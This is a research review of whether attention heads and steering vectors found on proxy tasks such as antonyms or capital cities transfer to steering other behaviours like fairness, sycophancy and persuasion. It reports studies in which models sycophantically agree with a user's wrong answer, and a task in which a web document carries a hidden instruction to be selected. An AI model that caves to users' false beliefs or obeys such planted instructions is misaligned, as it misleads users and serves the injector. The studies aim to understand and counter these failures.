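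Nadaf's main question was whether steering works only where a model already holds the answer in a readable form. Nadaf tested this with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the residual stream of an earlier layer to show which tokens would be most probable if the model stopped there. Nadaf counted a task as decodable if the answer's first token was among the ten most probable at some layer in more than 10% of cases, and as steerable if accuracy with steering exceeded 10%.

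Steering worked and the task was decodable in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, and neither was true in one. Nadaf had expected to find decodable tasks on which steering failed, but this happened in only three combinations. In the other ten, steering worked although the task was not decodable. The most striking case was capital cities in the Llama base model, where steering at layer 4 reached 88% accuracy (a table of averages over wordings gives 66.5%) while the logit lens never exceeded 5.6%.

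Some of this gap may come from the measures. Steering counted as a success if the right capital appeared anywhere in five generated tokens, but the logit lens score counted only answers whose first token was predicted to come next. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's next-token prediction, yet the score for capitals stayed below 8% at every layer even while steering was producing the right answers. The answers may therefore have often appeared a token or two too late to be included in the logit lens score.

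As a stronger check, Nadaf trained a small neural network to read the answer from the activations. It succeeded in five of the ten combinations, so in those the activations contained the answer in a form that the output step cannot read. In the other five, nothing Nadaf tried could read it. All ten involve simple tasks, and the 10% thresholds are low, but the results give good reason not to choose steering sites by looking for a readable answer. Steering tended to work best in early layers, between 2 and 8 in the clearest cases, while answers usually became readable only after layer 22. Okamoto and Sarti found the opposite order for a conversation partner's expertise, which was readable long before it affected the output, so choosing a layer by readability can mean steering too early as well as too late.

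### The method works much better in some models than in others

Todd and colleagues tested five models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 11 word-pair tasks. It compared each model's zero-shot accuracy when given a function vector to its accuracy when given five worked examples.

With settings close to the original ones, the vector reached at least half of the five-example accuracy in 47% of model-task combinations, and at least 90% of it in 20%. Searching over every layer, eight vector strengths and eight numbers of heads between 2 and 1,024 raised these figures to 76% and 52%. Both of these higher figures are optimistic, because a model with 32 layers has up to 2,048 combinations of settings, and the best one was chosen for each task on a test of only 50 words.

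The search also varied the number of heads, and a handful was not always enough. For capital cities in Mistral 7B v0.3, function vectors had no effect until they included 128 heads, and they kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Translating from English into other languages also tended to need 64 or more heads. Translating into English usually needed few, as did the linguistic and factual tasks. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures, including their numbers of layers and heads, but found nothing that explained the differences.

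The models may still be steerable despite these failures. Nadaf steered the instruction-tuned version of the same Mistral model on capital cities, above the 10% threshold, with a vector built without selecting any heads. But in some models, no small group of heads carries most of the information the task needs. A short list from patching may then be only the top of a long, gradual ranking, and copying the "ten best heads" recipe from GPT-J would miss most of the information.

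### Instructions use other heads than examples do

People usually give a language model instructions, not ten worked examples. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) built function vectors from instructions such as "Find the antonym" and compared two ways of selecting 20 heads in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One was the average indirect effect, with unrelated text replacing the instruction in the corrupted prompts. The other was layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network from the model's answer, dividing up the credit for it. A head scored highly if much of this credit passed through its attention to the words that define the task, such as "country" in an instruction to name a capital city's country.

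The two methods selected mostly different heads. When one list of heads was used for all tasks, the relevance method gave higher accuracy in every model, by up to 19.4 percentage points, and only its heads produced useful vectors for translation and capitalization. When Pham and colleagues selected heads separately for each task, the two methods performed about equally well. A single list chosen by patching can therefore fail on tasks where patching works well if heads are selected for each task. This means proxy tasks can mislead even when the target is another short exercise with a right answer.

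Pham and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Davidson and colleagues, which found that models use mostly different heads for instructions and worked examples, even when the task is the same. This limits the stability that Opiełka and colleagues observed, since patching finds much the same heads for English, French and multiple-choice examples, but not when an instruction replaces the examples. Prompts for testing fairness usually look more like instructions or ordinary text, so the heads found with few-shot antonym examples may be the wrong ones for those prompts, even if the task is still antonyms.

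Accuracy also depends on where the vector is put back. Pham and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 15.6 points by returning each head's average output to that head's own place in the model instead of adding the summed vector at one layer. When Adler and colleagues made the same change in Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads, average accuracy rose from 44.2% to 57.0%. The located heads are therefore often better places to intervene than a single layer of the residual stream, at least for the task used to find them.

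### Two lists of heads for the same task

Adler and colleagues compared patching with a way to select heads that needs no corrupted prompts or right answers. Their few-shot examples had the form "hot: cold", so each prompt ended in a colon. They averaged each head's output at that final colon and subtracted an estimate of its usual output at colons in ordinary text. They picked the ten heads with the largest difference. A head ranks highly if the task makes its output unusual, whether or not this helps the model to answer.

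In Gemma 2 2B, this list shared two or three of its ten heads with the patching list for the same task. Two random lists would share about half a head on average, so the overlap is better than chance but small. The next table gives the zero-shot accuracy of function vectors built from each list. Both columns use the plain sum of the heads' average outputs, so only the choice of heads differs.

| Task | Heads selected by patching | Heads selected by unusual output |
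|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 79% |
| Capital city | 91% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 96% |
| Country's language | 27% | 40% |
| Country's currency | 7% | 0% |
| English–French translation | 0% | 38% |

The two methods gave very different results on individual tasks, although their averages over the six tasks were similar (38% and 42%). Heads selected by unusual output were useless for capital cities, where patching did best, and patching failed on translation.

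These figures also depend on how the vector is built, so a poor result does not prove that the list of heads is poor. When Adler and colleagues subtracted each head's usual output before summing, accuracy with the patching heads rose from 57% to 82% on antonyms and from 7% to 38% on currencies.

The lists agreed better in GPT-J. The list based on unusual output included four to seven of the ten heads published by Todd and colleagues, and both lists gave almost the same accuracy on all three tasks tested. This could mean that GPT-J has several interchangeable sets of heads for each task, but the heads common to both lists might instead account for most of the accuracy. Testing a vector made only from the heads that the lists do not share would help to decide between these explanations.

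In Gemma, the two methods may have found different stages of one process. The heads found by patching were in layers 12 to 15, while the unusual heads were mostly in layers 6 to 9. The earlier heads could be collecting information from the examples, and the later heads could then be using that information. If so, either group's output could be enough to trigger the task in some cases, and neither group would be the task's only location.

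A model can often guess an antonym even when the examples are misleading, because opposites are a common association. On the corrupted prompts, Gemma still gave the right antonym a probability of 0.35, the highest of the six tasks, compared with 0.04 for translation. A patch therefore has less room to improve the answer, and Adler and colleagues found that patching ranked heads less reliably on tasks that are easy to guess.

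### What a list of heads can tell

Finding the same heads twice with one method doesn't guarantee that another reasonable method would find them. When Adler and colleagues repeated their selection with different examples of the same task, seven to ten of the ten heads stayed the same. Their version of patching also recovered seven or eight of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues published for GPT-J. But in Gemma, the two methods barely agreed.

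A high rank therefore means that a head was useful, or active, under one particular test. Lower-ranked heads may still matter, since several heads may have the same function and the test may give high scores to only some of them. Concept heads, for example, scored low under patching, although their outputs could steer the model.

How general the heads appear to be can also depend on the method used to find them. In Gemma, patching found much the same group for all six tasks, with the same head ranked first each time, whereas the heads with unusual outputs varied more from task to task. Someone who used only patching would conclude that the tasks share their machinery, but would be less sure after using only the other method.

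Two researchers using the same antonym task could choose very different layers to steer. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, one would choose layers 12 to 15 and the other layers 6 to 9. Both choices produce working antonym vectors, so success on antonyms cannot show which layers would be better for steering fairness.

Comparing the heads behind two different behaviours therefore requires the same selection method and the same kind of prompt for both. It also requires knowing how many heads two random lists would share, and how many heads stay the same when the selection is repeated on new examples of a single behaviour. In Gemma, three shared heads out of ten would be far more than random lists would share, but far fewer than would stay the same in a repeated selection.

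## Do different behaviours depend on the same heads?

The heads that Todd and colleagues found using antonyms also mattered for many other short tasks built from worked examples. Behaviours that look less alike can also share heads, depending on what the heads do. Heads that select and copy an answer often matter for several tasks, while heads that bring in a particular fact or social cue tend to be more task-specific.

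### Two word puzzles with mostly the same heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. In the names task, the model has to name the person who receives something. For example, after a sentence about Matthew and Robert, "Robert gave a ring to" should continue with "Matthew". In the colour task, the prompt lists three objects of different colours, and the model has to give the colour of one of them. Working backwards from the answer, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that measures a head's effect on one chosen later component while holding the other routes fixed.

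In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word (Robert, or the object in the question), and later "mover" heads copy a candidate answer to the end of the prompt. Between these steps, inhibition heads in the names task direct the mover heads' attention away from the repeated name, while a different group of heads in the colour task directs it towards the right object. Of the 32 heads that mattered for either task, 25 (78%) mattered for both.

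GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always named one of the three listed colours. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colours. Three were inhibition heads, and the fourth lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the names task. This result is good evidence that these heads interact in the same way on both tasks, but the intervention is not a practical fix because applying it requires knowing the right answer.

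The researchers picked the colour task because it seemed to need the same strategy as the names task, so the 78% overlap is probably higher than for a typical pair of tasks. They also analysed a task about choosing a plausible end year for an event. Of the 18 components that mattered for it, which include MLPs, three also mattered for names and four for colours. For recalling capital cities, four of the 16 components were shared with each task, and all four were mover heads.

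The overlap was also weaker in larger models. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer for each of the names and colour tasks. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, the model in which Niranjan and colleagues used antonyms to choose layers for fairness. Several of the names-task heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as mover heads on the colour task, so the model may use a similar procedure for both tasks, with different heads having the largest effects. But if two tasks with the same strategy can have no top-ten heads in common in this model, there is little reason to expect antonyms and fairness to depend most on the same heads.

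### How many shared heads chance would produce

Suppose two searches each return 16 heads from a model with 1,024, and the lists have nothing to do with each other. Each head on one list has a 16 in 1,024 chance of being on the other. With $k$ heads per list and $N$ heads in the model, the expected overlap is

$$k \times \frac{k}{N} = \frac{k^2}{N} = \frac{16^2}{1{,}024} = 0.25$$

About 22% of such pairs of lists would share at least one head, 2.4% would share two or more, and only about one pair in 640 would share three or more. Even three shared heads out of 16 would therefore be hard to attribute to chance. For lists of different lengths, the expected overlap is the product of the two lengths divided by $N$. The names and colour tasks in GPT-2 Medium had 29 and 28 heads, so they would share about two by chance, far fewer than the 25 they did share. In GPT-2 XL, two random top-ten lists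 would share 0.08 heads on average, so the overlap of zero is no more than expected by chance.

Overlap above chance is easy to get, because searches rarely pick heads from all layers equally. If both searches in the example returned heads only from the same eight of 32 layers, $N$ would effectively be 256 and the expected overlap would rise to one head. Heads that help with almost any text also raise the overlap between unrelated tasks.

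Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, measured this second effect. Pandey ranked the heads of twelve models by how much their behaviour differed between wrong and right user beliefs, and again between false and true plain statements. Each list held about $\sqrt{N}$ of a model's $N$ heads, so the overlap expected by chance was about one head. The two lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%. But control tasks about sentiment and topic also produced overlaps four to seven times the chance level. The overlap between antonyms and fairness would have to exceed that kind of baseline to be evidence of a link specific to those two.

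Multiples of chance are also misleading when comparing models. In Gemma 2 2B, Pandey's lists shared 13 of 15 heads, 12 times the chance level. In Llama 3.1 70B they shared 57 of 72, a smaller proportion but 56 times the chance level, because the model has more heads. The proportion is easier to interpret, especially next to the overlap between two searches on the same task. When Adler and colleagues repeated their own selection, the overlap was seven to ten heads out of ten.

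### General and specific heads within factual recall

A single task can depend on both kinds of head. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) studied prompts that ask for a country's capital in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Path patching showed that head 8 in layer 9 (L9H8) and head 0 in layer 10 (L10H0) had the largest positive effect on the right answer. Both attend to the country's name and copy it to the end of the prompt, where later MLPs help turn it into the capital.

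Head L9H8 was active for prompts about countries and inactive in the other tasks that Lv and colleagues tried. Its weights store some of the capitals and can produce them from the vector for a country's name alone. L10H0's weights store no such facts, and it was active in many tasks, including ones that the model can solve entirely from the prompt. Lv and colleagues describe it as an amplifier for whichever answer is already strong.

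Someone who searched for important heads using a capital-cities task would find both L9H8 and L10H0, but could not tell from their scores which one is specific to countries and which is used more widely. That requires comparing them on other tasks, and even this cannot fully establish that a head is specific, because it might be active on a task nobody has tested. If capitals were a proxy for a behaviour unrelated to countries, steering at L9H8 would be hard to justify. L10H0 would be a more plausible site, but changing it could affect many other answers.

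Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found a kind of head that is tied more to the task than to the prompt's format. They converted each head's output into words and looked for heads whose words describe the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an average of 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or worked examples, whereas function vector heads mostly differ between the two. Similar tasks shared many of these heads, and unrelated tasks often used different ones. Some of the heads may represent the task only weakly, because a head qualified if one of its top ten words matched the task in at least 10% of prompts.

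### Heads for a user's opinion and heads for the answer

Unlike in these tasks, the model's answer in a fairness task may depend on a social cue. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied one such cue, a user's stated opinion, and separated the heads that respond to it from those that retrieve an answer. They studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two other models with 7 and 9 billion parameters.

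They used four-choice science questions that the model answers correctly by itself but gets wrong once the user names a wrong answer. Each question appeared in three versions:

- The plain prompt has no opinion, and the model gives the right answer, say (D), helium.
- The deceptive prompt adds that the user believes the answer is (B), hydrogen, and the model agrees.
- The label-swapped prompt has no opinion but exchanges the letters, so that helium is now (B), and the model correctly answers (B).

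The model's answer changes from (D) to (B) with both altered prompts, but only the deceptive prompt contains an opinion. Chen and colleagues saved the plain run's activations at the last token, pasted them into each altered run, and measured how far each patch moved the model back towards (D). A head that retrieves answers should matter for both prompts, while a head that conveys the opinion should matter only for the deceptive one.

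When Chen and colleagues patched the whole residual stream in Llama, the label-swapped run barely changed up to layer 16 and then recovered sharply at layer 17. The deceptive run began to recover at about layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the last token several layers before the model retrieved an answer. An individual head's effect in one condition strongly predicted its effect in the other after layer 16 (r = 0.85), but only weakly up to that layer (r = 0.26). Some of these early heads had a large effect in the deceptive condition alone, and the paper calls the ten strongest opinion heads.

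Replacing the output of four opinion heads with their output from the plain run reduced agreement with the wrong opinion from 100% to 13.5% of the selected questions. Switching off one head raised accuracy on deceptive prompts by up to 44 percentage points and lowered it on plain prompts by at most six. In the other two models, more heads carried the opinion, but replacing ten of them reduced agreement to 19% and 23%.

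These tests are better evidence than the weak correlation. Chen and colleagues defined the critical layer as the last one at which patching the label-swapped run had almost no effect. Heads at or before that layer could hardly have large effects in that condition, so a low correlation was likely from the start. The strong correlation after layer 16 shows that answer retrieval works the same way with and without an opinion, but both conditions use the same multiple-choice questions, and two different tasks might share fewer heads.

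The set of opinion heads was fairly stable when the opinion took another form. The table shows how much the top-ten lists of early heads in Llama overlap.

| Form of the opinion | Compared with | Heads in common | Correlation of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer to an open trivia question | Original prompt | 8 | 0.85 |
| A wrong answer named after the model has answered correctly | Original prompt | 8 | 0.73 |
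| A description of the wrong answer that shares no words with it | Original prompt | 8 | 0.86 |
| Doubt alone ("Are you sure?") | Doubt plus a wrong answer | 4 | 0.27 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that doubt alone uses a distinct set of heads, some of which seem to suppress the model's original answer. "Distinct" is a little strong, because the overlap is above chance. Two random top-ten lists drawn from the 544 heads in layers 0 to 16 would share only 0.18 heads on average. Still, two forms of what most people would call the same behaviour shared less than half of their leading heads, so even a proxy task about sycophancy could miss important heads for another form of it.

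Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, more than doubled the effect of the leading early heads in Llama but left the effect of the answer-retrieval heads almost unchanged. Seven of the ten leading early heads and nine of the ten answer-retrieval heads were the same in the base version.

The study therefore suggests that choosing sites with a proxy task that has a right answer may find the heads that retrieve answers but miss those that respond to a social cue. The evidence is good for user opinions in factual questions in three fairly small models, but only suggestive for fairness. A name or religion in a job application is a different sort of cue from "I believe the answer is (B)", and may affect the decision through other heads, through MLPs, or through too many components for a short list to capture.

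Pandey's overlap of 67% between sycophancy and false statements doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the two studies used different contrasts. Pandey compared prompts in which the user was wrong with prompts in which the user was right. Both contain an opinion, so heads that merely register one should largely cancel out. That leaves the difference between true and false, which the task about plain statements also measures. Chen and colleagues also argue that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness more than opinion.

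### Persuasion and ordinary answer selection

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the heads behind a social influence are also used for ordinary tasks. The researchers gave four models factual questions with a passage arguing for a wrong answer, then copied each head's output from a run without the argument into the persuaded run. In Llama 3 8B, restoring one head, L17H24, raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 47 percentage points, compared with 12 for the next best head. L17H24 copies whichever answer option it attends to, and persuasion works mostly by redirecting its attention. The researchers call such heads decision heads.

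In a second task, the model selects the best of four web documents, one of which contains a hidden instruction to choose it. The top-ten lists for the two tasks shared seven heads in Llama and five in Gemma 3 12B, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. Both tasks involve manipulation and require a single-letter answer, so either feature could explain the overlap.

To test whether the decision heads are specific to persuasion, Sun and colleagues used BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias. Each question comes with an ambiguous context, where the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a longer context that supplies the missing evidence. They patched each head from the longer version into the ambiguous one and ranked the heads by how much they raised the probability of the answer the evidence supports.

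| Model | Decision head from the persuasion task | Rank on BBQ | Answers changed to the supported one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | L17H24 | 1 of 1,024 | 44.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | L29H11 | 1 of 768 | 47.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | L18H19 | 2 of 1,024 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | L24H29 | 1 of 1,152 | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | L24H31 | 3 of 1,152 | 1.4% |

The heads would be very unlikely to rank this high by chance. The decision heads evidently select answers in general, and persuasion works through them. This agrees with the sycophancy results, where the shared heads also retrieved answers, and retrieval in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B began at the same layer, 17.

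Sun and colleagues also compare their decision heads with heads that an earlier study identified in the language model Chinchilla as it answered multiple-choice questions. Some heads in Chinchilla attend to the letters A to D and copy the correct one to the output. The decision heads attend mainly to the end of each option's text, so they are more like another, less studied group in Chinchilla that gathers the content of the options. Because the two models are different, the comparison can show whether their heads do similar things but not how many heads the behaviours share.

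The BBQ result shows that the decision heads determined which option the model chose once it had evidence, but not that they control social bias. Sun and colleagues kept only questions where the model answered that it couldn't tell from the ambiguous context and answered correctly from the longer one. This excluded biased answers, so the test did not measure whether the heads respond to stereotypes.

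In persuasion, too, the cue seems to enter in earlier layers. Heads in those layers attend to keywords in the persuasive passage and change the representations of the answer options, which then attract the decision heads' attention. The BBQ test patched only the last token, so it could not show whether these earlier heads, which act on the option tokens, are also general.

If someone used multiple-choice hiring decisions to find which heads to steer, general answer-selection heads like these would probably rank near the top. They might overlap with the heads found on a factual proxy task in the same format. Steering them could change which candidate the model picks without changing how much weight it gives to religion, and the effect might disappear when the model writes a free-form assessment instead of choosing an answer letter.

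### Overlap depends on what one counts

Counting larger components can make unrelated tasks look alike. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Circuits of heads and whole MLPs, found with a fast approximation to patching, had an average index of 0.56, even though many of the tasks were unrelated.

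MLPs account for much of this overlap. In the two versions of Gemma 2 2B, they made up more than 93% of the circuits. The model has 208 heads but only 26 MLPs, and each circuit for a single prompt contained the top 10% of components, or about 23. If nearly all of those are MLPs, two such circuits must share around 20 components whatever the tasks are. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks had 17 components in common, of which only three were heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which heads often do when they contribute little. When Li and Subramani counted individual neurons inside the MLPs instead, the overlap fell to almost zero for nearly every pair of tasks.

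Their results also support a warning from the work on function vectors that the circuit found depends on the method used. Circuits found by two methods on the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between circuits that one method found on different tasks.

Low overlap between lists of heads can also be misleading. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied how an irrelevant fact can distract a model. For example, after reading that the capital of Japan is Tokyo, a model becomes more likely to give Tokyo as the capital of China. For each of 19 types of relation between words, they searched Llama 3.1 8B for the 80 heads whose removal best prevented this distraction. The lists differed but shared many heads. Removing the 80 heads that appeared most often more than made up for the harm from the distracting fact, with a score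 of 1.35, where 1 means full recovery. Removing 80 rarely found heads scored 0.08. Much of the difference between lists may therefore be noise in the lower ranks, and comparing whole lists can hide the important heads they share.

The overlap between tasks also depends on how importance is measured. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) compared the heads that a small translation model uses to resolve gender in different languages. The overlap was high for heads that attended strongly to the relevant words, but much lower for heads that improved accuracy when the researchers modified them. A head can therefore attend to the same words in two tasks but affect accuracy in only one.

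### Shared heads can do different things

Even if two behaviours really do share many heads, those heads may write different vectors for each. Patching can't show this, because a head writes a vector of thousands of numbers and patching reduces its effect to a single score. For example, a head that wrote (3, 0) when a statement was false and (0, 3) when a user expressed an opinion could rank highly on both tasks, although the two vectors are at right angles. Adding (3, 0) would then add nothing in the direction that represents the opinion.

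Pandey found that five models used many of the same heads for false statements and for users' opinions on contested questions with no factual answer. But the direction for agreeing with an opinion was nearly at right angles to the direction for factual correctness, with a cosine similarity between −0.14 and 0.14. Yang and colleagues give examples from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct of single heads whose output changes with the task. One head's output corresponds to words like "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. Another head produces "opposite" for antonyms and "multiple" for plurals.

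A shared head can also affect different parts of the model in different tasks. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave five models the same facts about which of three points were connected, and asked either whether a path ran from A through B to C or whether A was connected directly to C. In the smallest model, changing the question more than doubled one head's influence on a later head. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, editing an early activation without changing the written instruction made the same heads respond to a different fact.

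Mohapatra and Bassett also found that the pattern of influence between components changed more from task to task than the pattern of their importance for the answer. The difference was large in one model but under one degree in another. It is also hard to interpret, because nearly all the importance was at a single late site, so the importance pattern had little room to change. The other results are clearer. They come from comparing two questions about the same facts, and these questions are far more alike than antonyms and hiring decisions.

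A difference in direction between two behaviours is a bigger problem for reusing a vector than for reusing a site, because one can still build a new vector for the target behaviour at the same site.

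## Do heads or vectors found on one task control another?

A direct way to test a proxy task is to use the heads or vector found on it to change behaviour on another task. Researchers have done this with truthfulness, beliefs and cultural knowledge. It often works when the two tasks require much the same thing, and tends to work less well as they diverge. None of these tests used heads or vectors found on antonyms or factual recall to steer a value such as fairness.

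The tests also differ in whether they reuse only the sites and build a new direction there, reuse only the direction, or reuse both.

### Swapping heads between truthfulness and reasoning

In *LOFIT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) trained small changes to the attention heads of three fairly old models: Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. The method has two steps, and both leave the original weights fixed.

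The first step selects the heads. Each head gets a vector of scaling factors $A$, which strengthens or weakens each number in the head's output $z$:

$$z \leftarrow (1 + A) \odot z$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two vectors element by element. Training adjusts the factors on at most 500 examples of the task, with a penalty that keeps most factors near zero. Yin and colleagues then kept the 3% of heads with the largest factors, or 32 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B.

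The second step discards the scaling factors and trains an offset vector $v$ for each selected head:

$$z \leftarrow z + v$$

The offset is the same for every prompt, so it works like a steering vector, except that it comes from training instead of a difference of means.

The experiments used three tasks. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, such as what the red liquid from a cooked steak is (myoglobin, not blood). In MQuAKE, the model must reason as if some fact were different. In CLUTRR, it reads a short story about a family and must work out how two members are related. With heads selected on TruthfulQA itself, the method raised accuracy on that task from about 30% to between 57% and 61%, depending on the model.

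Yin and colleagues then selected heads on one task and trained the offsets on another. Using heads from another task lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by up to 10 percentage points compared with using TruthfulQA's own heads. The full method had gained 28 to 30 points, so even the worst swap kept roughly two-thirds of the improvement. But in Llama 2 13B, heads from another task could do worse than random heads, so localizing on a proxy task can be worse than not localizing at all. In that model, random heads scored 54.3% on TruthfulQA and the task's own heads scored 56.7%.

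The models also did consistently better on MQuAKE with heads chosen on that task, while on CLUTRR, using another task's heads did little harm. Yin and colleagues suggest that CLUTRR is easy enough for the models to learn at many sites. The harm from a badly chosen site therefore depends on the target task as well as the proxy.

The lists of heads for different tasks shared less than a third of their heads. That is far above the 3% expected by chance, but repeating the selection on the same task gave nearly the same heads each time. On TruthfulQA, the lists were not interchangeable despite this partial overlap.

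These heads were found by training, not by patching. A head scores highly if rescaling it improves the answers, whether or not the model was already using that head for the task. This score is closer than a patching score to measuring whether a head is a good place to intervene, which is what matters for steering. But the experiment therefore can't show how well heads found by patching would transfer. And because the offsets are trained on the target task, they can partly make up for badly chosen heads. Ordinary steering vectors, computed as a difference of means, can't adapt in this way, so swapping heads might reduce performance more with them.

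### Similar short tasks share useful heads

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, came closer to changing only the site. They used 57 short tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection. For each task, they averaged every head's output over prompts with worked examples. They then trained a number between 0 and 1 for each head, which set how much of this average replaced the head's output on a prompt without examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy reached 90%, compared with 77% for prompts with ten worked examples.

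To compare tasks, they turned each number into a yes-or-no choice and patched one task's averages into the heads selected for another. The averages stayed the same, so only the choice of heads could change the result. Tasks tended to share the heads that mattered only when the tasks were similar. Patching had suggested more sharing on the same collection, so the selection method matters here too.

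Similarity between tasks does not reliably predict whether heads found on one will affect another. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identified heads that help a model recognize the possible labels in a film-review task, then switched off the top 3% of heads while the model did six other classification tasks. In three Llama models, accuracy fell to almost zero on a second film-review task and on two tasks about whether one text implies another, but it fell less on SNLI, a third task about implication. In Yi-34B, the effect was large on SNLI instead of on the second film-review task. Switching off heads can show that several tasks need them, but not that steering those heads would improve the answers on any of those tasks.

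### Directions from photographs and code change answers about beliefs

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, kept the heads fixed and swapped the directions. They used three tasks with the same structure but different content:

- In the belief task, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves. The truck then moves to Juniper Lane, and the model has to say where Alice would look for it.
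- In the photograph task, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the model has to say where the photograph shows it.
- In the code task, one Python list is either a copy of another, which keeps its old values when the original changes, or a second name for the same list, which changes too.

In each task, the answer depends on whether a record is out of date. To find heads that track this, Sahin and colleagues patched Qwen2.5 14B Instruct between pairs of belief prompts. Both prompts in a pair had the same correct answer, but the belief was out of date in only one. They took the 32 highest-ranking heads and removed those that also ranked in the top 22 for retrieving the answer. This left 22 of the model's 1,920 heads, all in layers 28 to 36.

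For each of these heads, they computed the difference between its average output on prompts with current records and on prompts with outdated ones. They did this separately for each task. To test a direction from source task $S$ on target task $T$, they changed the output $z_h$ of each head $h$ as follows:

$$z_h' = z_h \pm \lVert d_h^{T} \rVert \, \frac{d_h^{S}}{\lVert d_h^{S} \rVert}$$

Here $d_h^{S}$ and $d_h^{T}$ are the head's average differences in the source and target tasks. The fraction is the source difference scaled to length 1, and the factor before it gives it the length of the target difference. The sign depends on whether the record in the target prompt is outdated or current, so that the edit always pushes the model towards the other status.

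The effect of an edit is how far it shifted the logits towards the other answer, beyond the shift from a random direction of the same length. On belief prompts, the effect was 20.9 for the belief direction, 23.2 for the photograph direction and 15.6 for the code direction. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the target task's own direction.

| Source of the direction | Belief prompts | Photograph prompts | Code prompts |
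|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photograph | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

As a second control, they shuffled each set of directions among the 22 heads, and the effect stayed within one logit of zero. This is good evidence that the three tasks share something specific at these heads. The transfer may be slightly better than the table shows, because each task's own direction had the advantage of being tested on the same prompts used to build it.

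The directions transferred well to belief prompts but less well to the other two tasks. The code direction had 75% of the full effect on belief prompts, while the belief direction had 36% on code prompts. The angle between the two directions is the same in both cases, so something else must cause the difference, such as how the later layers respond.

The similarity of two tasks' patching scores also predicted poorly how well directions transferred between them. Across all heads, the scores for belief and code were the most alike (a correlation of 0.90) and those for belief and photographs the least (0.76), yet directions transferred better between belief and photographs than between belief and code. Three pairs of tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the earlier evidence that two tasks can use the same heads in different ways.

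A large shift in logits does not always change the model's answer. In a separate experiment, Sahin and colleagues subtracted a belief direction from the residual stream on prompts where Alice's belief was out of date. This moved the logits by 13.5 towards the other location, but the model changed its answer to that location in only 5.3% of cases. They do not report how many answers changed when they steered the 22 heads.

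Sahin and colleagues controlled for the choice of direction but not for the choice of heads. For photograph and code prompts, they steered at heads chosen using the belief task as a proxy, and this had an effect. But they did not repeat the steering at heads chosen on photographs or code, or at random heads, so it is unclear whether the belief task found especially good sites for steering on photograph and code prompts.

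### From a person's name to their city

The study closest to ordinary steering concerns a model's assumptions about a user's culture. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "Which of the following names is most likely to be my name?" and offered one American answer and one from another country. Models often chose the American answer even when the question was in Turkish or Russian, but they chose the local one much more often if the prompt began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey".

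The researchers built steering vectors for Gemma 2 9B from the difference between prompts with and without this sentence. They built one set from questions about names only and another from all four types of question in the study, then tested both sets on each type. The table shows how often the model gave the local answer.

| Type of question | No steering | Vector from names | Vector from all four types | Country stated in the prompt |
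|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's city | 46.6% | 89.6% | 87.3% | 100% |
| User's name | 55.2% | 77.1% | 73.4% | 91.4% |
| Local customs, written by an AI model | 48.4% | 62.4% | 61.4% | 84.4% |
| CulturalBench, an existing test | 74.2% | 79.8% | 79.3% | 88.2% |

The vector from names worked better on cities than on names. It closed 81% of the gap between no steering and stating the country for cities, but only about 40% for the last two types of question. The vector from all four types did no better on those two, even though it used examples of them. Those questions may therefore be harder to steer, and the weaker results are probably not due to a failure of transfer.

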